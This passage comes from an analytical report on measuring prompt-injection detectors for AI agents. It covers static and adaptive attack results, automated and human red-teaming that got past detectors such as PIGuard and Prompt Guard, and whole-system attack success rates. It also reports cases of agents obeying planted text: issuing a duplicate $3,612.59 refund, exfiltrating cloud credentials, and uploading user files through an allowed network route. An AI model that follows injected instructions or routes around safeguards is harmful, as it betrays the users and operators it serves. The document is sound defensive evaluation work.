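The comparison of seen and unseen attacks is imprecise because only nine attacks were unseen, and Liu gives no interval for the difference. If those nine appeared about as often as the others, they account for roughly 85 of the 584 injected outputs. If every output is treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±12 points. If PIGuard tends to catch or miss all copies of an attack together, the margin could approach ±35 points. The result rules out a very large benefit from having seen the strings, but not a moderate one. The nine unseen attacks may also be easier to detect than the others.

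*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that further training on data of the same kind as the paper's test data raised PIGuard's recall on ordinary indirect injections from 24.0% to 94.3%. This is good evidence that training data limits the detector, but it doesn't show which property of the data matters, because the new training texts presumably resembled the test texts in wording as well as form.

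Other detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron was trained on agent inputs, according to its documentation, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prismor was trained on two collections of prompts and caught 72.2%. Liu suggests that Prismor did well because AgentDojo's attacks are blunt commands that resemble direct injections, which would mean that an attack's wording also affects detection. *WAInjectBench* (2025) likewise found that some detectors for web agents recognise attacks with explicit written instructions fairly well but largely fail on attacks without them.

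Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs published enough training data for an audit, and they also differ in age, size and the length of text they accept. The search looked only for word-for-word copies, so it would have missed paraphrases. A more direct test would train the same model twice on the same attack strings, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs, and compare the two versions' recall on a new agent. Until someone runs that test, the form of the training inputs is a plausible but unproven explanation, though worth asking a maker about.

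### Weak points of the replay

The 1% threshold on AgentDojo depends on very few harmless outputs. Liu planted three kinds of attack separately and left the same 195 outputs unchanged each time, so the 585 harmless texts are 195 texts counted three times, and 1% of them is one or two distinct outputs. A few high-scoring harmless outputs made the threshold for the Llama judge so unstable that the judge's 55.3% recall has an interval of 26.6% to 75.2%.

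Liu also chose each threshold on the harmless texts used in the test, which favours the detectors. The AgentDojo set favours them further by leaving out the clean versions of the 144 outputs that carry attacks. These clean versions seem harder to classify than the harmless texts in the set, since ProtectAI v2 flagged about 63 of them (44%) at its default threshold. With the attacks added, it flagged only 58.6%.

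The tools return tidy invented records, whereas a real mailbox contains long threads, signatures and broken HTML. A live agent may also make more calls than the replay contains, because Yao and colleagues mainly recorded the calls that change τ-bench's database, and an agent might look up several records before making one change. Each extra output is another chance for a false alarm, so the share of τ-bench tasks blocked in practice could be higher.

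The choice of injection point affects recall. Liu put the τ-bench attacks in product names and acknowledges that other detectors might have done better if the attacks had been in reviews or sellers' messages. Horizon-Labs' 100% recall applies only to InjecAgent's instructions placed in product names.

Liu is the paper's only author and used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. Liu reviewed the work and takes responsibility for it. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but an error in a script could easily shift them, as the labelling mistake in the first attempt shows, so an independent rerun would be valuable. Liu has published the code to rebuild the test sets and reproduce the figures.

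All the attacks were static. Debenedetti and colleagues say that testing a defence with only AgentDojo's default attacks is an unsuitable way to measure robustness. Liu accepts that an attacker who targets a particular detector would lower its recall. The false-alarm results do not depend on the attacker, and a company can reproduce them with its own tools more easily than the rest of the replay.

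## Tests with attackers who adapt to the detector

The tests described so far used static attacks, which were written in advance and not changed when the detector caught them. An adaptive attacker learns that a message failed, changes it and tries again. Recall on static attacks is an average over a fixed collection, so it can overstate how well the detector works against an attacker who can search for messages it misses.

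### Repeated attempts

The detector in the example audit misses 3% of attacks. If every attempt is an independent draw from attacks like those in the test, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

P(at least one miss) = 1 − recall*ᵏ*

For 100 attempts at 97% recall, this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. The attacker has an even chance after only 23 attempts.

| Recall | Chance of a miss in 10 attempts | Chance of a miss in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
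|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 97% | 26% | 95% | 99 |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate, which is the rule of three in reverse. Raising recall from 97% to 99.9% means the attacker needs to send about 30 times as many messages. That would deter some attackers, but sending 3,000 emails costs very little.

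Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can make the formula's figure too high or too low. The formula overstates the risk whenever an attacker keeps sending texts that pass or fail together. A detector normally gives the same text the same score, so sending one message 100 times is equivalent to a single attempt with a 3% chance of a miss. If the attacker instead sends five variants of each of 20 templates, and the detector catches either all five or none, there are only 20 independent attempts, and the chance of at least one miss is 46%.

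Learning by the attacker has the opposite effect. Suppose the chance of a miss is 3% on each of the first ten attempts and 10% on each of the next ten, because the attacker has begun to work out what the detector reacts to. The chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts is then 74%. If the detector is publicly released, the attacker may also have practised on a private copy, and the first email the company receives could get past it.

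The company can stop the series early if it notices the attempts. At 97% recall, 100 attempts in a day would set off about 97 true alarms. In the example mailbox, these would be mixed with about 1,000 false alarms, so a high false-positive rate makes a persistent attacker harder to spot.

### Static recall as a ceiling

The example audit's 97% recall combined 99.5% on attacks with stock phrases and 74.5% on attacks that imitate office correspondence. Recall falls to 74.5% against an attacker who knows this and sends only the second kind, and to zero against one who has found any of the 30 missed texts and can use it unchanged. An attacker who can pick the texts that pass most often will do at least as well as one who draws at random from the same texts, so 97% is an upper limit on recall against that attacker.

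This holds only if the attacker chooses texts for their ability to evade the detector. Someone who wants the assistant to send money might prefer a text that the detector catches more often, if the model is more likely to follow it once it gets through. The ceiling also assumes that the detector and its threshold stay the same.

Recall in ordinary traffic could be higher than 97%, because many senders may copy well-known phrases and never find out whether they worked. If all the injections in the mailbox were of the stock kind, recall would be 99.5%. It could also be well below 97%, as the tests on unseen sources showed.

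### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of the defences change the prompt, three retrain the model, four are detectors and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates over 90% against most of the twelve.

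An attack success rate is the share of attacked scenarios in which the attacker achieves their goal against the whole system. With a detector in place, an attack succeeds only if the detector passes the text and the model then follows its instructions.

The study distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and sees either the output with its probabilities or the output alone. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

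#### Results for the detectors

An automated search attacked the detectors, revising its texts based on earlier results. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario and received the detector's score and verdict after each one. All 80 scenarios came from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Liu replayed. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the agent completed.

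| Detector | Success, fixed attack | Success, search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the attack success rates against Prompt Guard, Protect AI and Model Armor as above 90%, although two of the three are 90% in the detailed figures. A 90% success rate means that the search found at least one working text in 90% of the scenarios. The detector may have caught most of the other texts the search tried, so the rate does not imply that recall fell to 10%.

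PIGuard did best, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it, which fits its many false alarms in Liu's replay. A detector that flags so much harmless text will also stop some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors they saw resist attacks would still do so if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, so a static test would have made the undefended agent look safe. But the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a detector and with Prompt Guard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

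The PIGuard row also contains evidence that attempts are not independent, because 29% of scenarios survived 800 queries. If every query had the same chance of success in every scenario, the median of 46 queries would imply a chance of about 1.5% per query, and almost no scenario would survive that many. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, and further queries there achieved little. Nasr and colleagues report that the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. They expect several separate searches per scenario to do better than one long one.

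#### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, and the platform showed them whether they had succeeded. They did not know whether a defence was in place. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, covering several defences and models. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of the search, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the stronger attacker. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

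The success rates per submission look very different. Against Prompt Guard, only 1.0% of submissions succeeded with GPT-5 Mini at its low reasoning setting, while 23.8% succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a detector, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3%. This difference doesn't show that the detector helped the attackers, because the prizes rewarded short texts, so people kept submitting new versions after their first success, and different people may have worked on the two challenges.

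These attackers saw either the detector's score or the agent's every step, which is more information than an email sender would usually have. The study therefore shows what a well-informed attacker can do, but it does not estimate how common such attackers are. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, as one limited part of a wider defence.

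### The gap between static and adaptive results

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences under five kinds of fixed attack and six kinds of adaptive attack. The adaptive attackers observed the defended agent's behaviour but had no access to its internals. For each defence, the comparison uses whichever attack worked best. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model itself to ignore instructions in tool outputs. Some results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, are below.

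| Defence | Success, best fixed attack | Success, best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Average of all seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The average rose by 20.1 points on this model and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. But the fixed-attack column covers 420 cases and the adaptive column only 40, because of the cost. He and colleagues chose those 40 from cases in which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended agent. Some of the rise therefore comes from harder cases, and the attack success rate against the undefended agent also went up by 11 points.

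PIGuard's 44-point rise is too large to dismiss in this way, although the interval for 20 successes in 40 cases is wide, at about 35% to 65%. The average success rate across all six adaptive attacks was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence, so PIGuard gave no visible protection on these cases.

Very high static recall does not prevent such a fall. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a "sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool output to remove suspected instructions. It had 99.53% recall with no false alarms, and no attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent's model. They then ran a three-stage test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using each later stage only where the previous stage's attacks had failed. The first stage used one of the benchmark's own attacks, and the second used seven new fixed templates. In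 the third, an automated attacker with knowledge of the defence could revise its text over up to ten rounds.

| Defence | Success after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, had a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. Most of its decline came in the second stage, before any attacks had been adapted. A new set of static attacks would have exposed its weakness, so a low attack success rate on an old benchmark may partly reflect the age of the attacks. The sanitizer's performance fell more against the adaptive attacker. These results cover one task suite, and the people who proposed the sanitizer also designed the test.

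#### Web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate websites for a user. The attacker controlled a pop-up on the page and tried to make the agent download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but did not have its weights, and could try at most ten versions of a page.

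The adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of 91.99% of runs across eleven defences for agents that read the page's code as well as screenshots, and 91.87% across ten defences for agents that see only screenshots. Much of this success did not depend on adaptation, since fixed pages averaged about 81% and 78% against the same defences. Against undefended agents, fixed pages succeeded in 89.3% and 92.0% of runs, and most of the defences hardly lowered those rates.

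Adaptation made a large difference where a defence had worked against fixed pages. With SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, fixed pages had a success rate of 15.9% against the first type of agent and 24.3% against the second. Adapted pages raised those rates to 80.6% and 78.3%.

The adapted pages also worked on agents that the attacker had never queried. Zhang and colleagues tested pages optimised against one model on two other models behind the same defences, and the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs on average. Limiting how often a stranger can test the company's own assistant is therefore only a partial safeguard.

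A detector's maker might respond by training it on the attacks that got through. Zhang and colleagues did this with a detector called WARD, and the attack success rate on the fixed attack pages fell from about 90% to zero. But WARD's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups of the same design rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag the pop-ups themselves. The test attacks also came from the same source as the training attacks, and nobody adapted them to the retrained detector.

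### A filter with no recorded leaks

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations of a chatbot whose operator's instructions contained three secrets. One configuration had no defenses. An automated attacker sent ten direct injections per round for up to 500 rounds. It saw only the chatbot's replies and built on whatever had worked. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind.

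Every defence that screened messages or instructed the model eventually let the model leak all three secrets in one reply. The defence most like an injection detector screened incoming messages with fixed patterns and a language model. It failed first, in round 39, after at most 390 messages.

Output filtering was the exception. The filter blocks any reply that contains part of the secret instructions, and Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in what they describe as 15,000 attacks. The total is unclear, because they ran two configurations with the filter three times each, at 5,000 attacks per run, which makes 30,000 attacks.

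A more serious problem is that the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact matches with the secret text. As Deep and colleagues acknowledge, a secret disclosed in altered form could pass the filter without being counted. The count of zero leaks therefore supports the claim that the filter blocks exact copies, which is useful but close to what the software does by design. The result is also of little use for assessing an email assistant, where the harm may be a payment or a forwarded message and there is no fixed list of strings to block.

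The study's evidence on test length is more widely useful. One of the other defences repeats the security rules before and after the main instructions. In a 25-round campaign, it had one minor leak in 250 attacks (0.4%). In a 277-round campaign, the leak rate was 3.8%, and all three secrets had been lost by the end. At a constant 3.8%, one would expect nine or ten leaks in the first 250 attacks, so the attacker had probably improved.

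Deep and colleagues also point to long stretches of failure that ended in a sudden success. This is weaker evidence of learning, because rare successes with a constant probability would look much the same. Either way, a tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have been far too optimistic.

### When an adaptive test finds no break

A successful attack proves that a defence can fail under the access and budget the attacker had. A test in which every attack fails proves much less, because the attackers were not a random sample from any population. Another attacker might have had a better idea or more time. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can, at best, fail to prove that a defence is broken.

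How strong MetaSecAlign looks depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Fixed attacks succeeded in about 5% of cases in both studies that tested it. In He and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, the best attack, a search with up to 200 queries per case, succeeded in 25%. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on a 70-billion-parameter version, using up to 800 queries. The models and cases also differed, so the extra queries can't explain the whole gap.

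The same caution applies to He and colleagues' own defence, RETA, which trains the model to check each action against the user's request. None of their six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than three of 40 cases (7.5%, with a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 20%). RETA's developers ran the test themselves, and an outside team with a larger budget might succeed more often.

Three of these studies attacked detectors that other people had built, and none of the detectors resisted the attacks well. Attack success rates were lowest in tests by He and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, where the best adaptive attack succeeded in 25% of cases with Prompt Guard and 35% with PIGuard. The rate was also 35% with no defence, so most of the resistance came from the model. He and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but Nasr and colleagues, who were not, reached a similar conclusion about both detectors.

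Another group of defences has the agent plan its tool calls before it reads any outside text, so that an injection can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out because most of their own attacks were bound to fail against them. He and colleagues left them out because the existing benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison. These defences can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what an email contains. Testing them properly would need tasks in which the agent has to act on outside text that an attacker can influence.

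## Tests of the whole system: from a missed injection to harm

For a single attempted injection, the rough formula for expected harm becomes a product of four probabilities. The last one allows for software that refuses the action, and the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harm) = P(arrives) × P(missed | arrives) × P(obeyed | missed) × P(permitted and harmful | obeyed)

A detector audit estimates only the second factor, 1 − recall. The third factor covers only the attacks that the detector missed, whereas a test of the model alone measures the share of all attacks that the model obeys.

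### Why the separate failure rates can't be multiplied

Suppose the company in the example audit switches the detector off and sends the 1,000 test attacks straight to the model, which obeys 100 of them. The detector misses 30 of the same 1,000 attacks when it is on. Multiplying the two rates, 10% and 3%, gives the share of attacks that are both missed and obeyed only if the model obeys the missed attacks as often as the others. In that case the share is 0.3%, or three attacks. If the model obeys 60% of the missed attacks, the share is 1.8%, or 18 attacks.

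| | Obeyed | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Flagged | 82 | 888 | 970 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Separate tests of the detector and the model reveal only the totals, which are compatible with anything from 0 to 30 attacks in the top left cell. With *m* for the miss rate, *o* for the share obeyed and *r* for the correlation between the two,

P(missed and obeyed) = *m* × *o* + *r* √( *m*(1 − *m*) × *o*(1 − *o*) )

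In the table, *r* is about 0.29, so a fairly modest correlation makes the model obey missed injections six times as often as it would if the failures were independent. At the example mailbox's 10 injections a day, that would be once every five or six days instead of about once every 33 days.

Evading the detector and succeeding against the model are plausibly positively correlated. An injection that reads like a colleague's request contains none of the stock phrases a detector has learned, and the model may treat it as part of its task. Attackers who can observe the whole system also keep the texts that get past both, as the automated search by Nasr and colleagues did. The correlation could be negative for other attacks, since a text scrambled enough to evade the detector may be unintelligible to the model.

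The company can avoid the problem by planting the attacks in a test mailbox, running the assistant with the detector on, and counting the forbidden actions. A thousand independent attacks would be enough to tell the two cases apart, because the 95% intervals don't overlap. The interval is about 0.1% to 0.9% for three successes and 1.1% to 2.8% for 18.

### Recall on the attacks that work

Testing the whole system with and without the detector also measures the detector's recall on the attacks that matter, which are those the model would obey. Dividing the attack success rate with the detector by the rate without it gives the share of these attacks that the detector misses. In the table, that share is 18 out of 100, so recall on these attacks is 82%, compared with 97% on all attacks.

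Anthropic's published figures allow this calculation for agents that use a web browser. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked, and the improved ones stopped more than four in five. This assumes the attacks were equally strong in all three conditions, which may not be true if the attacker adapted to the safeguards.

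### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate covers every step from the injection's arrival to the attacker's goal, so it depends on how the tester defines that goal. Suppose two hypothetical assistants each receive 10 injections a day, and their models follow half of the injections the detector misses. One assistant can only read mail and summarise it for the user, while the other can also pay invoices.

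| | Read-only assistant | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 99% |
| Injections obeyed per day | 2 | 0.05 |
| Average damage of each | $5 (a misleading summary) | $20,000 (a false payment) |
| Expected loss per day | $10 | $1,000 |

If the tester counts only unauthorised payments, the read-only assistant has an attack success rate of 0%, even though its detector misses 40% of attacks. The payment assistant has a better detector but loses a hundred times as much money. An attack success rate counts every success equally, so a buyer also needs to know how much each success would cost.

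A developer also needs to state whether a reported rate counts attempts or scenarios, because the payment assistant's 0.5% per attempt becomes 39% over 100 independent attempts.

### Developers' figures for their own systems

Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% on single attempts and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic does not state whether additional safeguards were on, so the figures could describe the model alone or the model with detectors around it.

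The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been 99%, so the scenarios again differed in difficulty.

#### Fixed attacks on several developers' models

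In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the tests it ran before release, Anthropic says it retired Agent Red Teaming because its models were scoring close to the maximum. The replacement test comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 fixed attacks, selected because they worked on more than one model.

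The attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, measured both. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran on their public endpoints, which may have had some. Any such safeguards should have helped the other models, so they don't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic does not treat its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as directly comparable, because competitors had developed attacks against that model.

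#### Adaptive attacks with and without safeguards

The same system card includes three adaptive tests. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, people hired to break a system, with 10 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. The models ran with extended thinking, reasoning at length before acting.

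| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |

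The safeguards in the first four rows are detectors that use probes to screen tool results. They cut successful attacks against Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. A single recall figure for the probes could not have predicted both results.

The comparison is rough because results also vary by chance between runs. With another model, Claude Mythos 5, the attacker broke 8 coding scenarios with the probes off and 11 with them on. That increase is probably due to chance, since a detector is unlikely to have helped the attacker.

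An average over attempts can also hide a weakness concentrated in one scenario. The 0.54% for Opus 5 in computer use corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the others. With only 14 scenarios, the 95% interval for the share of scenarios that can be broken runs from about 1% to 31%.

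In the browser test, the safeguard was auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the 0% can't be attributed to the probes alone. The test reports no results for the probes alone, even though every copy of Claude Cowork runs them. The evidence for auto mode comes mainly from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, on which about 400 of 1,290 attempts worked without safeguards and one worked with auto mode on. By the rule of three, even with zero broken scenarios out of 129, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be breakable.

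The probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that they therefore fail independently, but checking at different points does not guarantee this. Both might miss a request to forward a document to a plausible-looking colleague. The measured 0% does not depend on independence, since the test ran the two together.

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk discovery with each attempt. That is a fair point about the number of attempts, but the coding attacker was trained against earlier models, and one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

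What an agent can operate may matter as much as which model it uses. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An email company would therefore learn little from the coding result.

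Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also says that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A company that upgrades its model has to repeat the whole-system test even if it keeps the same detector.

### Spotting a chance to intervene

An injection may enter many steps before it causes harm, so the software has another chance to stop it. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

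In one scenario, the agent had to reconcile a shop's refunds. After it issued a legitimate refund, the tool's response included a planted note claiming that an earlier refund on another order had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, believed the note and refunded that order again, for $3,612.59. It then listed the payment in an otherwise complete report. The note worked by making a false claim, so a detector trained on commands might not have flagged it.

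Liu and colleagues collected 479 successful attacks of this kind and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. They identified 3,112 points at which the agent was about to deliver a message or make a tool call with a lasting or outside effect. At each point, an auditing program receives the history so far and the pending action, and either allows or blocks the action. Their program, PAA, uses a language model to trace each part of the action to the text that influenced it. PAA blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written changed it in a way the user's task does not justify.

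With Claude Sonnet 5 as its language model, PAA blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack. It also blocked 6.0% of Claude Code's other actions and 7.7% of Codex's. In a replay of the recorded runs, the first block fell on an action that advanced the attack in 87.5% of the attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7% of the Codex runs.

Liu and colleagues describe the result of about 88% as opportunities to intervene, not attacks prevented. The recordings came from agents that nobody had blocked, so they don't show what an agent would do after a block. It might ask the user for help, or it might reach the attacker's goal by another route. In about 5% of the Codex runs, PAA's first correct block also came after an earlier step of the attack had gone through. Showing prevention would require live runs with PAA switched on and a check at the end for whether the money had moved.

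PAA also interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs in which the agent took an outside action or made a lasting change, and it withheld the final result in 8% to 14% of all harmless runs. Liu and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. They did not test attacks aimed at PAA itself, whose language model has to read the attacker's text.

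### Defences that do not depend on recognising an attack

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers can still limit what an injection can do after both the detector and the model have failed. A detector audit does not measure these limits, because they do not change the detector's scores.

Limited permissions are the simplest example. An agent with no access to a password can't reveal it, whatever it reads. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt's routine setup steps concealed a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network traffic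 and file access would have stopped the attack.

Such limits make the agent less useful. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't reply to messages. Attackers can also sometimes get around the limits. Claude Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs it. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic closed this route by rejecting requests that carried any key other than the user's.

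Other designs keep untrusted data away from planning. Liu and colleagues describe CaMeL, which separates the trusted sequence of steps from the data they handle, and IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to the tool calls in a plan. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system that controls where information from each source may flow. The rules hold however persuasive the injected text is, but like plan-first agents, these designs have difficulty with tasks whose next step depends on the contents of an email.

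The software can also ask a person to confirm risky actions, which takes time and depends on the person's attention. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as they saw more requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so we can't conclude from the approval rate alone that users were careless. A better test would plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and measure how often people approve them. Anthropic reduced the number of requests by 84% by letting the agent work freely inside a restricted environment.

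## Evidence from deployed systems

A detector's recall is hard to measure from the records of a system in daily use. The system receives real attacks, but the records show only which texts the detector flagged. Missed injections are logged among the harmless outputs, and nobody has a reason to look at them unless they cause damage that someone notices.

### Why misses go unobserved

On an average day in the example mailbox, the detector flags 9.7 injections and about 1,000 harmless outputs. Even if a reviewer reads every alert and labels it correctly, the company learns only that the detector caught 9.7 injections. Very different detectors could produce that number:

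| Injections arriving per day | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 13.9 | 70% | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| 97 | 10% | 9.7 | 87.3 |

Someone has to review the outputs that passed to tell these rows apart. In the first row, about 99,000 outputs pass each day and an average of 0.3 of them are injections, or one in 330,000. A reviewer who picks outputs at random would have to read about 330,000 to find one miss on average. At a minute each, that would take 5,500 hours, and the reviewer would still have a 37% chance of finding none. Measuring recall with any precision requires finding several misses, which means reading millions of outputs.

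A smaller review would not rule out low recall. Suppose the company reads 10,000 unflagged outputs and finds no injection. By the rule of three, up to three in 10,000 could still be injections, which is about 30 a day. Since the detector catches 9.7 a day, its recall could be as low as 25%.

### Cheaper ways to look for misses

The company can test the live system by sending injections to its own test accounts. It might write 100 emails with harmless goals, such as getting the assistant to add a certain word to a summary, and count the alerts. If the detector flags 97, the 95% confidence interval for recall on emails like these is about 91.5% to 99%. The emails pass through the real software at the real threshold, so they can expose faults that an offline audit would miss, such as a tool whose output bypasses the detector. But the company chose the attacks, and any that the detector was trained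 on will inflate the result. If the maker retrains the detector on flagged texts, the company needs new emails for the next test.

A second detector offers another estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For detectors A and B,

estimated recall of A = injections flagged by both / injections flagged by B

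Suppose 1,000 injections arrive over 100 days, and A catches 970 and B catches 800. If the two detectors fail independently, A will also have caught about 776 of B's 800, and the estimate of A's recall is a correct 97%. But detectors trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks. If B catches only five of the 30 that A missed, the overlap is 795 and the estimate rises to 99.4%. The company would then think A had missed about six injections. Someone also has to read everything that B flags and A passes, which could be close to 1,000 outputs a day if B has a 1% FPR.

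Reviewers can also concentrate on unflagged outputs with scores just below the threshold. This works if the attacks the detector missed scored close to the threshold, but Biswas found that released detectors gave most missed attacks scores close to zero. Suppose the reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs each day and a random 1,000 of the other 98,000. Over the 100 days, 10 of A's 30 misses fall in the first group and 20 in the second. The reviewers find all 10 but have only a 19% chance of finding any of the 20. If they count each miss they find once, they will usually estimate recall at 99%. Counting each miss from the second group as 98 removes the bias on average, but finding just one would lower the estimate to 90%.

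The last method is to start from damage, such as an unauthorised payment, and search the logs for the text that caused it. This finds the misses that matter most, but not those the model ignored or whose effects nobody noticed. If the model follows one missed injection in ten and people notice half of the resulting damage, the company would expect to trace one or two of the 30 missed injections. There is about a one in five chance that it would trace none, and it might then conclude that the detector had missed nothing.

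Tracing also depends on complete logs. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, describes a flaw that let users access files through Copilot without leaving a record in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not notify customers. An attacker may also falsify records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events a client program sends with those the analytics software receives, since a discrepancy may indicate tampering.

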